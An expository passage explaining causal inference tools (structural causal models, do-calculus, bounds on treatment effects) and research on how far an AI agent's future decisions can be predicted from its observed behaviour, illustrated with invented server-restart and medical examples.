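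The total in the agent's log is more informative than either rate. Of a thousand servers, 600 recovered under the agent, the same number as under the operators, so replacing the operators made no difference to recovery.

### Replacing one policy with another

That replacement is the intervention that matters for deployment. The company sets the policy rather than any particular restart, and the new policy determines how restarts depend on severity.

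Woodward's conditions apply to the decision to deploy as well as to a decision to restart. If the company installs the agent in the same week as better hardware, the independence condition fails, because a rise in recovery may be due to the hardware. If engineers watch the servers more closely after the launch, deployment may affect recovery by a route that bypasses the agent's policy.

A safety argument has to predict the result of the replacement before it happens. Let c be the context, meaning what the agent observes before it acts, and let π(x | c) be the probability that policy π chooses action x in that context. Then:

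P(y | do(π)) = Σ_c P(c) Σ_x π(x | c) × P(y | do(x), c)

For each context, the inner sum averages the effects of the possible actions, weighted by how often the policy would choose each. The outer sum averages these results over contexts, weighted by how common they are. The formula assumes that the policy has no information about the outcome beyond c, that replacing the policy does not change how common the contexts are, and that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it.

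For a third invented company, suppose that half of all faults are due to full memory and half to a failing disk:

| | Recovery if restarted | Recovery if left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 90% | 40% |
| Failing disk | 10% | 50% |

Restarting every server gives 50% recovery and restarting none gives 45%, so on average a restart helps a little. An agent that restarts only the servers with full memory does much better:

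0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

An agent that restarts only the servers with failing disks does much worse:

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

Both agents restart half of all servers, so someone who knew only the average effect of a restart and how often each agent restarts servers could not tell which agent would achieve 70% and which 25%.

The formula also separates the two predictions in a safety argument. π(x | c) is the probability that the system takes action x in context c, and P(y | do(x), c) is the probability that outcome y follows. The second is needed only for actions the policy would take. For example, if an agent never restarts a server with a failing disk, we can predict the results of its actions without knowing what such a restart would do.

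### Why randomising the action works

In Woodward's example of a proper intervention on the barometer, an experimenter uses a random number generator to choose between a high and a low reading, then moves the dial there and nails it in place. After enough repetitions, storms will be just as common after high readings as after low ones.

The reason is easiest to see from two sums. Let u stand for everything other than the restart that affects whether a server recovers, recorded or not:

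P(y | x) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) × P(u | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) × P(u)

As before, the sums differ only in their weights, which the operators' choices skew towards minor faults. If a fair coin decides which servers to restart, u has the same distribution among the restarted servers as among all faulty servers (P(u | x) = P(u)), whatever u contains. The observed frequency then estimates the effect of the action. The restarted servers and the others will still differ somewhat by chance. In the first company, a trial on a thousand faults would estimate the difference in recovery rates with a standard error of about three percentage points.

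Choosing an action at random does not make it an intervention if the probabilities depend on something that also affects the outcome. Suppose a program restarts servers with minor faults with probability 80% and those with severe faults with probability 20%. Every choice is random, yet in the first company the program's log would show the same 78% and 42% as the operators' log, apart from chance variation. Language models also typically choose their outputs partly at random, with probabilities that depend on the input, so this randomness does not turn an agent's actions into interventions. If the log records severity, however, the analyst can compare restarted servers with the others at each level of severity to estimate P(y | do(x), c), which the policy formula uses.

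A coin toss also can't satisfy Woodward's other conditions by itself. Frozen servers still won't respond to restart commands, and if operators divert traffic before each restart, the trial's estimate of the restart's effect will include any effect of the lighter load.

This account agrees with much of the regularity view. The result of a randomised trial is another table of restarts and recoveries, and the analyst can read the effect directly from the frequencies without appealing to hidden powers or a system of equations. But the analyst has to know that the trial was randomised, because the second company, which decided on restarts by coin toss, would have the same recovery rates as the first, where operators used their judgement.

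A defender of regularities could reply that the reliability of coin tosses is itself a regularity, since tosses have never tended to select the healthier servers or patients more often. That seems fair, but people learned this regularity from experience outside the log. They also have to extend it to unmeasured causes of recovery, though no one has checked that coin tosses are unrelated to those causes.

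## What must be added to observed frequencies to compute an action's effect?

If a coin flip determines which servers get restarted, an analyst who knows this can estimate the effect of restarting from the log. But most logs record decisions that people or programs made for a reason, so the analyst needs some other knowledge of how the data came about. Structural causal models are a standard way to write this knowledge down, and they can be used to prove how little an analyst can infer about an action's effect without it.

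### Structural causal models

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as a list of four things, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

- V is the set of variables that the model explains, such as a fault's severity, the restart and the recovery;
- U is the set of unobserved background factors, whose causes lie outside the model;
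- F contains one function for each variable in V, which gives its value from some of the other variables in V and some of the factors in U;
- P(U) is a probability distribution over the background factors.

They assume that no variable affects itself through a loop. The functions and the values of the background factors therefore determine every other variable, and all the randomness comes from P(U).

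For the company whose operators favour minor faults, let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model is then:

Severity = minor if u₁ < 0.5, otherwise severe

Restart = yes if u₂ < 0.8 (minor fault) or u₂ < 0.2 (severe fault), otherwise no

Recovery = yes if u₃ < 0.9 (minor fault) or u₃ < 0.3 (severe fault), otherwise no

The equation for recovery does not include the restart, so restarts have no effect on recovery in this model. The analyst finds the probability of an observation by adding up the probabilities of all the background-factor values that produce it. For recovery after a restart, this gives the same 78% as before.

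The intervention do(restart) removes the second equation and puts "Restart = yes" in its place. The other equations and P(U) stay as they were, so half the faults are still minor and recovery comes to 60%. In the company that goes by serial numbers, the equations are different:

Restart = yes if u₂ < 0.5, otherwise no

Recovery = yes if u₃ < 0.42, or if u₃ < 0.78 and Restart = yes, otherwise no

The same replacement gives 78% here. In both cases the analyst assumes that the replacement doesn't change the other equations. That assumption would be false if restarting everything used up the spare capacity that makes restarts work.

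The chapter's simplest example is a game in which someone rolls two dice and announces only their sum and difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be zero. But if the person announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is zero remains one in six.

In a medical example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Most of the resistant patients also have hypertension, and doctors usually give a drug to patients with hypertension. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would if nobody did, because the drug helps resistant patients and kills the rest. Under the doctors' current practice about 44% survive, more than under either rule, because the patients who get the drug are mostly the ones it helps. If someone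 looked only at the 74% and 32% figures and built a system that treated everyone, survival would fall from 44% to 25%.

### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Association covers what one can expect after seeing something, written P(y | x). Intervention covers what would happen if somebody did something, written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals cover what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, given what did happen. An analyst with the full model can answer questions at all three levels. For a counterfactual, the analyst keeps only the values of the background factors that fit what happened, then runs the altered equations on those values. In the medical example, only about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived if they had taken it.

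*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that questions about interventions are typically about the future and counterfactual questions about the past. People writing a safety argument before deployment therefore mostly need answers about interventions, while accident investigators want counterfactuals.

Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose that a large randomised trial finds 78% recovery with a restart and 42% without. Restarts may rescue 36 servers in every hundred and harm none, or they may rescue 58 and break 22 that would have recovered if left alone. The trial would have the same result either way, because nobody can both restart a server and leave it alone during the same fault. Among servers that did not recover when left alone, a restart would have saved 62% in the first case and all of them in the second.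 The average effect doesn't distinguish the two cases, which matters to a company that holds an agent responsible for servers it breaks.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Two models are equivalent at a level if they imply the same answer to every question at that level. For a particular model M, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every model equivalent to M at the lower level is also equivalent to M at the higher one. If interventions collapsed to associations, an analyst could use any model that fit the log to predict the effect of restarting every server.

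Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost all structural causal models, none of the levels collapses. A finite list of probabilities describes all of a model's answers, so we can treat the model as a point in a space with finitely many dimensions. "Almost all" means that the models in which some level collapses take up zero volume in this space. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has probability zero of being one of them.

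Exceptions can exist even though they have zero volume. In a model with no randomness, experiments settle every counterfactual, because each experiment can come out only one way. Zero volume also doesn't show that exceptions are rare in practice, because neither nature nor engineers draw mechanisms at random, and engineers often try hard to make software deterministic. But in all these exceptions, it is the results of interventions that settle the counterfactuals. Observations alone never settle the results of every intervention, because for every model there is another that fits the same observations perfectly but gives a different result for at least one intervention.

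The proof shows how to build the other model. If some of the variables depend on each other, one can replace all the mechanisms with a single hidden factor that sets every variable, so that no variable affects any other. If the variables are all independent, one can add an effect that doesn't change the observed data. In one example, giving every patient a treatment would raise survival from a half to three quarters, but the quarter whom it would save never get it, so treatment and survival are uncorrelated.

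Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version that uses a topology instead of a measure of volume. The topology specifies when models count as close to each other. In this topology, the models whose experimental results fix all the counterfactuals form a *meager* set. A set is meager if it is a countable union of pieces, each so thin that every open region contains a smaller open region that misses the piece.

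This version also limits what statistical tests can verify. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if some sequence of tests accepts it with a probability approaching one when it is true, and keeps the rate of false acceptances below a fixed limit when it is false. The verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets of the topology. The exceptions form a meager set, which has no open region inside it, so even unlimited ideal experiments could not verify that a system is one of them. Therefore, no assumption strong enough to derive all counterfactuals from experiments can be statistically verified.

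These theorems concern inference *without assumptions*, so they do not rule out computing causal effects from observational data. Researchers do this routinely by assuming something about the model that the data do not show. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the subject as requiring assumptions beyond those of associational analysis, and *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) puts special emphasis on such assumptions. Some causal questions may also be settled even when a level fails to collapse, since a single open question is enough to prevent collapse.

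More computing power does not help either. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, notes, citing Xia and colleagues, that even a neural network flexible enough to fit any pattern cannot in general recover the effects of interventions from purely observational data. A larger network might fit the server log better, but it still could not distinguish the two companies, because their logs are the same. Thomas also argues that progress towards artificial general intelligence is limited by theory and not by data, but that much bigger claim needs more support than this result provides.

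### Causal graphs

Few analysts know the exact equations. They are more likely to know which variables appear in each one, and they can draw this as a causal graph. An arrow runs from A to B if A appears in the equation for B. A dashed arrow with two heads joins A and B if they share unobserved causes. Analysts make their strong claims by leaving arrows out. If they draw no arrow from restart to severity, they assume that restarts do not change how bad a fault is. If they draw no dashed arrow between restart and recovery, they assume that nothing unrecorded influences both.

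Data can rule out some graphs, but often several remain. One of the chapter's examples can be pictured as three warning lights in a row, X, Z and Y. Suppose X is on or off at random, Z copies X with a 10% error rate, and Y copies Z with the same error rate. Now suppose the wiring is reversed, so Y is random, Z copies Y and X copies Z, with the same error rates. Under both wirings, neighbouring lights agree 90% of the time, the outer lights agree 82% of the time, and once Z is known, seeing X adds no information about Y. Each of the eight combinations of lights is as common under one wiring as under the other, so nobody could tell which wiring is real by watching the lights. But if somebody switches X on by hand, Y will be on 82% of the time under the first wiring and 50% under the second.

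We could learn more by watching if X and Y were both random and Z depended on both. X and Y would then be uncorrelated, which neither of the wirings above allows. Papineau's researchers use this pattern when they infer that anxiety and weight each influence blood pressure. Ibeling and Icard mention stronger assumptions under which observational data are enough to learn the whole model: every equation is linear, and the unobserved factors are independent and not normally distributed. These assumptions may be reasonable for some continuous measurements, but recovery is a yes-or-no outcome and does not fit such a linear equation.

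Time stamps would show that restarts come before recoveries. That would rule out an arrow from recovery to restart, but not the dashed arrow, which is the one that matters for the servers.

Even the correct graph and the observed frequencies may not be enough to compute an action's effect. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same graph, in which X affects Y and a hidden factor affects both. The models generate identical observations, but the probability of Y when somebody sets X to 1 is 1/8 in one and 5/8 in the other. An effect is *identifiable* from a graph if all models that have this graph and fit the same data give the same effect. The analyst can then compute it from the graph and the data, without the models' equations.

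### Back-door adjustment

Suppose the log includes severity and the analyst assumes that nothing else influences both restarts and recoveries. Severity has arrows to both restart and recovery, so a path runs from restart through severity to recovery. Pearl calls a path between action and outcome a *back-door path* if it begins with an arrow pointing into the action. Such a path can carry an association that is not due to the action's effect.

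Holding a variable fixed usually blocks the paths that run through it. The exception is a variable that two arrows on the path both point to. Such a path is already blocked, and holding that variable or anything it affects fixed opens the path. For example, two dice are independent, but among throws that add up to seven, anyone who knows one die can work out the other.

Under Pearl's back-door criterion, a set of variables Z is suitable for adjustment if it contains nothing that the action affects and it blocks every back-door path. The effect of the action is then:

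P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Severity meets the criterion, so for the servers:

P(recovery | do(restart)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

The analyst gets this figure from the log and the graph, without running an experiment or knowing the equations.

For the log with a column for free memory, the criterion excludes that column because free memory is an effect of restarting. That company's causal graph has no back-door path to block, so the raw 78% is correct. The criterion answers Cartwright's question about which factors to hold fixed, but only for someone who already has a causal graph. Bareinboim and colleagues quote her slogan "no causes-in, no causes-out" as the informal version of their theorem.

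Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, derive the back-door formula from a more general one, the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986. To use the g-formula, an analyst takes the probability of each variable given its direct causes, drops the terms for the variables that the intervention sets, puts the chosen values into the remaining terms and multiplies them. Summing the products over the variables of no interest gives the intervention's effect. The formula also handles a series of actions, such as a restart followed by a rollback if the restart fails. If no unobserved factor influences more than one variable, an analyst can compute the effect of any intervention this way. Bareinboim and colleagues warn that most real situations violate this condition.

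In one example in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, doctors tend to give one of two drugs to sicker patients, so that drug can have the lower survival rate even if it is the better one. Adjusting for the health information that the doctors used removes the distortion. This assumes that they used nothing else, which researchers can't confirm from the doctors' records. But Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen explain that an idealised randomised trial could in principle test the assumptions behind the g-formula, which is not true of some assumptions that researchers need for counterfactuals. The server company could compare the formula's 60% with the result of a month of choosing by coin toss.

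### The rules of do-calculus

Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Each rule has a condition that the analyst checks on the graph, after deleting certain arrows. Leaving aside any other variables that the analyst sets or observes, the rules allow the following steps:

- drop an observation, if it provides no further information about the outcome;
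- replace an action with an observation of the same value, if no open back-door path connects the two variables;
- drop an action altogether, if it has no influence on the outcome.

The back-door formula takes three lines to derive. Let x be a restart, y recovery and s severity:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_s P(y | do(x), s) × P(s | do(x))

= Σ_s P(y | do(x), s) × P(s)

= Σ_s P(y | x, s) × P(s)

The first line follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The next line drops the action from the last term, because restarting a server doesn't change the severity of its fault. The final line replaces the remaining action with an observation, because among faults of equal severity, only the restart's effect connects restarts with recoveries. The result contains no do(x), so the analyst can estimate every term from the log.

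The rules can succeed where the back-door criterion fails. Bareinboim and colleagues give a graph where this happens, which can be illustrated with an invented server example. Monitoring software gives each fault an alarm score and uses the score to assign the fault to one of two teams. The team decides whether to restart the server, and affects recovery only through that decision. The log has no column for severity. Hidden wear in the hardware affects both the score and recovery, while how busy the site is affects both the score and the team's willingness to restart. Unless the analyst holds the score or the team fixed, a back-door path from restart through team, score and wear to recovery stays open. But because wear and busyness both affect the score, holding either the score or the team fixed opens another path.

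The solution is to imagine assigning teams at random. Restarts would then depend only on the team and on how busy the site was, neither of which affects recovery by another route, so the recovery rate among restarted servers would equal the effect of restarting. The analyst doesn't have to run this experiment, because adjusting for the alarm score is enough to compute its result. With w for the score and z for either team:

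P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y, x | z, w) P(w) / Σ_w P(x | z, w) P(w)

If the graph is right, both teams must give the same answer, so the log could also show that the graph is wrong.

Do-calculus is complete, meaning that its rules can derive any effect that is identifiable from a graph and the available data. If they can't derive an effect, no other method can derive it from the same graph and data. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as an engine that takes a question, a model and some data, and determines whether the question has a computable answer. It doesn't determine whether the model is true, which is the part of a safety argument that people are most likely to dispute.

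### Actions missing from the record

The agent that sees severity restarts every server with a minor fault and none with a severe one. Suppose its log records severity and severity is the only confounder. The analyst still can't use the back-door formula to predict what would happen if a new agent restarted every server. The formula includes P(recovery | restart, severe), which can't be estimated from the log because no server with a severe fault was restarted.

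Statisticians say that such data lack *overlap*. Overlap requires that every action has some chance of occurring in every context that matters. The definition of identifiability in *On Pearl's Hierarchy* includes this requirement, because it covers only data in which every combination of values has a positive probability. Without overlap, more data of the same kind do not help. If q is the unknown recovery rate of severely faulty servers after a restart, then:

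P(recovery | do(restart)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × q

This could be anything from 45% to 95%. A statistical model may still produce a figure for q, perhaps by assuming that a restart makes as much difference to a severe fault as to a minor one. But the log cannot confirm that assumption. The human operators' 100 restarts of servers with severe faults are enough to estimate the 30% with a standard error of about five points.

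Overlap is harder to achieve when the context is recorded in more detail. An agent that reads the whole error log before acting may never see the same context twice, so the record would contain at most one action per context. The analyst then has to group similar contexts and assume that the differences within a group do not matter. Alternatively, *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) notes that one simple kind of bound still applies when every case is unique in its recorded features.

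### Bounds without causal assumptions

Suppose again that the log has no column for severity and that the analyst assumes nothing about how the operators chose. Each recovery rate is then an average of a known part and an unknown part:

P(recovery | do(restart)) = 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × q

P(recovery | do(no restart)) = 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × r

This time q is the share of the servers left alone that would have recovered after a restart, and r is the share of the restarted servers that would have recovered without one. Both could be anything from 0 to 1, which gives the ranges found earlier, 0.39 to 0.89 for restarting every server and 0.21 to 0.71 for restarting none. The effect of restarting is the difference between the two recovery rates. It is smallest when the restart rate is at its lowest and the other at its highest, and largest in the opposite case:

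0.39 − 0.71 = −0.32

0.89 − 0.21 = 0.68

Robins and the economist Charles Manski both derived bounds of this kind around 1989. Manski presented his in a working paper, *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989), and later writers named them Manski bounds.

Without the log, the effect could be anything from −1 to 1. The log halves the width of this range from 2 to 1. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that such bounds are often uninteresting in practice because they often include zero. For a yes-or-no outcome they always do, since any range one unit wide between −1 and 1 must include zero. Without further assumptions, then, we cannot tell from a log of this kind whether restarts help or harm on average.

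The bounds on each recovery rate may still be useful. If a company's other safeguards are sufficient when at least 35% of faulty servers recover, the lower bound of 39% is enough to justify an agent that restarts every faulty server, without any assumption about how the operators chose which servers to restart. If the company needs 50% to recover, the log isn't enough to determine whether the agent would meet that requirement.

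Adding severity to the log doesn't narrow the range by itself. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), which is about reducing deaths among hospital patients, computes separate bounds for patients with different recorded characteristics. For the servers, the same approach puts recovery under universal restarting between 72% and 92% for minor faults and between 6% and 86% for severe ones. Averaging these ranges gives 39% to 89% again. Narrowing the answer to a single 60% required assuming that severity was the *only* confounder.

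Weaker assumptions narrow the range but don't reduce it to a single value. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) discusses two that Manski's work made standard. One is that the treatment never harms anyone. If a restart never prevents a recovery, the 21% of all servers that recovered without a restart would also have recovered with one, so restarting every server would give a recovery rate of at least 39% + 21% = 60%. The other is that the people who got the treatment had prospects at least as good as everyone else's. If operators tended to restart the servers with better prospects, then q is at most 0.78 and r is at least 0.42.

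| What the analyst assumes | Recovery if all restarted | Recovery if none restarted | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about effects or choices | 39% to 89% | 21% to 71% | −32 to 68 |
| A restart never prevents recovery | 60% to 89% | 21% to 60% | 0 to 68 |
| Operators restarted more promising servers | 39% to 78% | 42% to 71% | −32 to 36 |
| Both of these | 60% to 78% | 42% to 60% | 0 to 36 |
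| Severity is recorded and is the only confounder | 60% | 60% | 0 |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends this way of reporting, which shows readers how much each assumption contributes. Under both of the weaker assumptions, the remaining range runs from 0 to 36 points, with the two invented companies at its ends. A reader who has seen a restart ruin a failing disk can reject the assumption that restarts never do harm and return to the wider range that doesn't depend on it.

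The log can sometimes refute an assumption. *A First Course in Causal Inference* mentions the possibility that people choose the treatment exactly when it would do at least as well as the alternative. If the operators had chosen this way, they would have left alone only the servers that would recover without a restart but not with one. All of those servers would then have recovered, but only 42% did.

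Another way to narrow the bounds is to find something that influences the action but has no other connection with the outcome, which economists call an *instrument*. Suppose that a rota, drawn up without regard to faults, gives each of two operators 500 of the thousand faults. The totals are the same as in the original log:

| | Restarted | Of these, recovered | Left alone | Of these, recovered |
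|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 350 | 255 | 150 | 45 |
| Operator B | 150 | 135 | 350 | 165 |

If every fault led to a restart, the recovery rate would be between 51% and 81% based on operator A's faults, and between 27% and 97% based on operator B's. Since the rota made the two groups of faults alike, the true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 51% and 81%. With no restarts, the two ranges are 9% to 79% and 33% to 63%, so the true rate is between 33% and 63%. The effect of restarting is then between −12 and 48 percentage points. *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* credits this approach to Manski and compares it with one by James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil that requires stronger conditions. Here, the analyst must assume that the operators affected recovery only through their restarts. If operator A also cleared disk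 space while working on a server, the narrower range could be wrong.

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* lists two assumptions behind even the widest bounds, which are sometimes called "no assumptions" bounds. The records must be a random sample of the cases in question, and what happens to one case must not depend on how others are treated. An agent that restarts every server in a data centre at once could violate the second assumption, and recovery could then fall below 39%.

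## How far does past behaviour settle what a system will do in new conditions?

Every calculation so far has treated the agent's policy as known. A policy of restarting every faulty server is easy to describe, but someone writing a safety argument has often only watched the system act, in conditions unlike those it will be used in. They have to infer the policy from that behaviour and work out which actions it will lead to in new conditions.

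People often predict what a system will do in new conditions by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and someone who describes it this way can guess how it might behave as the climate changes. Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind use this example in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, where they work out how much this approach can predict about an AI system's behaviour.

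### What the observer gets to see

A structural causal model, called the system's world model, describes the system's beliefs. Its variables include what the system observes, its decision, and its utility, which measures success between 0 and 1. Nothing inside the system has to resemble this model, as long as the model matches the system's behaviour.

Two assumptions connect the world model to behaviour. The system chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to its world model. It is also *grounded* in the domain where people have observed it, which means that its world model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision there:

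P̂(v | do(d)) = P(v | do(d)) for every decision d

P̂ is the probability in the system's world model, P is the real probability, and v is any combination of values of the variables. A system that learned by trial and error in that domain might come close to this.

Bellot and colleagues assume an observer who knows much more than anyone with the server log. This observer knows the effects of every decision in the observed domain, from unlimited data, and sees the utility that the system tries to maximise. An observer could learn those effects from records only if the system had tried every decision in every context, perhaps while exploring early on. Because the effects are known, confounding between decisions and outcomes is not a problem. The remaining question is how the system will decide when it knows that a shift has occurred, meaning a change in what produces one of the other variables.

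### A medical system with two possible world models

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease. Blood pressure, which is in state 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. The system now has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure in state 1. Which treatment will it choose?

Suppose that there are five equally common types of patient, which differ in ways that nobody records. Without the second drug, types 1 and 4 have blood pressure in state 1 and the others in state 0. Two world models, A and B, agree on this but have different equations for the outcome:

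| Patients who become healthy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0, blood pressure in state 1 | Type 4 | All except type 1 |
| Treatment 0, blood pressure in state 0 | Types 1, 3 and 4 | Types 3 and 4 |
| Treatment 1, blood pressure in state 1 | All except type 2 | Types 1 and 4 |
| Treatment 1, blood pressure in state 0 | Types 2 and 4 | Types 1 and 2 |

In the observed domain, each patient's own blood pressure determines which row applies. In both models, types 3 and 4 become healthy with treatment 0, and types 1, 2 and 4 with treatment 1. The models therefore give the same outcomes for every patient observed so far, and treatment 1 is better in both because it works for 60% of patients, compared with 40% for treatment 0.

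The second drug moves types 2, 3 and 5 into state 1, so only the rows for that state still matter:

| Patients who become healthy with the second drug | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 40% |

A system with model A will keep choosing treatment 1, while one with model B will switch to treatment 0. Even if the system had chosen treatment 1 every time since it stopped exploring, its record would fit both models equally well.

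Like the problem of the two server companies, this one comes from the causal hierarchy theorem, but here the rival models are beliefs the system might hold. At most one of them is true of the patients. A system can therefore make the right decision every time in the observed domain and still choose the worse treatment after the shift.

### Ruling out a decision

Bellot and colleagues call a system *weakly predictable* in a given context, after a given shift, if the observer can rule out at least one decision. To be ruled out, a decision must be worse than some alternative under every world model compatible with the record. The system is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability could be enough for a safety argument if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

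Their first theorem states exactly when this is possible for a shift that fixes some variable at the value z. Suppose the system took decision d in every case in the observed domain. Let s_d be the share of cases in which the context was c and the variable already had the value z, m_d the average utility in those cases, and r_d the share in which the variable had some other value. The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if, for some other decision d,

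m_d s_d / (s_d + r_d) > (m_d* s_d* + r_d*) / (s_d* + r_d*)

If the lowest expected utility of d under any compatible world model exceeds the highest expected utility of d* under any such model, the system will not choose d*.

The reasoning is the same as for the bounds on restarting servers. Cases in which the variable already had the value z show what to expect when the shift sets it to z. The variable had another value in a share r_d of cases, and for those the world model could predict anything.

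The medical system has no further context, so both denominators are 1. With treatment 1, 40% of all patients had blood pressure in state 1 and became healthy, and 60% had blood pressure in state 0. Fixing it in state 1 could therefore give a success rate anywhere from 40% to 100% in the system's world model. For treatment 0 the range is 20% to 80%. The lowest possible advantage of each treatment over the other is then:

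Treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

Treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8

Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Treatment 1 is worse by 40 percentage points in some compatible world model, such as model B, and treatment 0 is worse by 80 points in another. Without any data both bounds would be −1, so the record narrows the possibilities. But it doesn't make treatment 1 the more probable choice, because the bounds don't assign probabilities to the world models.

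No results could have ruled out a treatment here. Even if treatment 1 had cured everyone with blood pressure in state 1 and treatment 0 had cured none of them, the lowest possible value for treatment 1 would have been 40% and the highest possible value for treatment 0 would have been 60%. When there is no further context and the decision doesn't affect the shifted variable, the formula can rule out a decision only if the variable had the value z in more than half of the observed cases. Predictions about a particular context are harder. If the context makes up 1% of cases, the variable must have had the value z in more than 99% of all observed cases, unless the observer knows more about how the variables are connected.

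The condition can be met when the shift makes a common situation permanent. Suppose an agent either restarts a faulty server or rolls back its latest update. Traffic was heavy during 90% of the faults on record, and in those cases 80% of restarts and 30% of rollbacks worked. At a new site, traffic is always heavy. The agent's world model must then give restarts a success rate between 72% and 82%, and rollbacks one between 27% and 37%. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the agent will restart servers at the new site.

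### Several domains and vague shifts

Observing the system in more than one domain tightens the bounds, provided that the system is grounded in each. Suppose the new site also switches off all spare servers, and only 40% of recorded cases combined heavy traffic with no spare servers. Each decision's range is then 60 percentage points wide. If the observer also has records from a trial site that switched off its spare servers and had heavy traffic 90% of the time, the range shrinks to 10 points. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding a domain like this never loosens the bounds. The observer can also take the lowest value for one decision from one domain and the highest value for the other decision from another domain.

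The opposite case is a shift that the system knows about only vaguely. If the system learns that the process that determines patients' blood pressure has changed, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. The lower bound is −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the record contains.

Partial information about the new conditions can help predict what a system will do. A hospital might know that 90% of its older patients have blood pressure in state 1, compared with 40% in the original group, without knowing why. If the system knows this too, treatment 1 can be worse than treatment 0 by at most about 55 points. The bound on how much worse treatment 0 can be than treatment 1 stays at 100 points. These bounds are not always the tightest possible, so a system might be predictable even when they don't rule out any decision.

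### Perceived fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues count a decision as fair by a system's own world model if that model implies that the same person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Suppose that 70% of people in one group do well after a decision. The world model could imply that anywhere from none to all of them would have done well as members of the other group, so the implied change from switching groups lies between −70 and 30 percentage points.

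This range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so behaviour can't show that a system believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is nearly fair. An auditor can still count how often members of each group get a loan or a treatment, because those rates don't depend on what the system believes.

Behaviour reveals somewhat more about perceived harm. Bellot and colleagues define a decision as harming someone if that person would have done better under a baseline decision. The earlier randomised trial was consistent with restarts breaking anywhere from 0% to 22% of servers. A system grounded in that domain could believe any figure in this range, but none outside it. The formula printed in the theorem would give 20% to 42%, which must be a mistake, since only 22% of servers failed to recover after a restart. It fits the share of servers that would recover with or without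 a restart.

### Rough beliefs and unknown goals

Real systems are unlikely to satisfy the assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues relax them one at a time. If the world model's probabilities can differ from the observed ones by up to 0.1, the bounds in the medical example fall to −0.55 and −0.88. They found these figures by sampling distributions close to the observed one and keeping the worst result. Sampling can miss the worst case, so calculating it directly is safer. If the probability of any event can be off by up to 0.1 for each treatment, the direct calculation gives bounds of −0.6 and −0.9.

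A system may also fail to choose the better of two options when they are close. The observer then has to show that one beats the other by more than some margin. Restarts beat rollbacks at the new site by at least 35 points (72% against 37%), so the prediction holds for a margin of 20 points but not for one of 40.

A mistake about the system's goal can be more serious. The medical system might have learned to pursue its own notion of health, which usually agrees with the measurement that doctors care about but sometimes doesn't. Suppose that whenever a patient is healthy by the doctors' measure, the system agrees at least 90% of the time. The table compares this case with the others:

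| What the observer can assume | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All the original assumptions | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.1 (sampled) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system's goal agrees in 90% of healthy cases | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No known link between the system's goal and the doctors' measure | −1 | −1 |

Causal knowledge can narrow the predictions. If the observer knew that, in the system's world model, nothing unobserved influenced both blood pressure and health, the success rates among patients in state 1 would apply to everyone. These were 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0, so the system would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker assumption, that there is no such hidden influence among patients who are alike in some recorded respect. This tightens the bounds but does not always give a single answer.

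Inverse reinforcement learning is the field that studies how to infer a goal from behaviour. It usually starts from a policy and a model of the environment and looks for the goal that would make the policy a good one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that this fully determines the goal only if the researcher knows the best policy in several environments. Bellot and colleagues instead know the utility and need to infer the world model.

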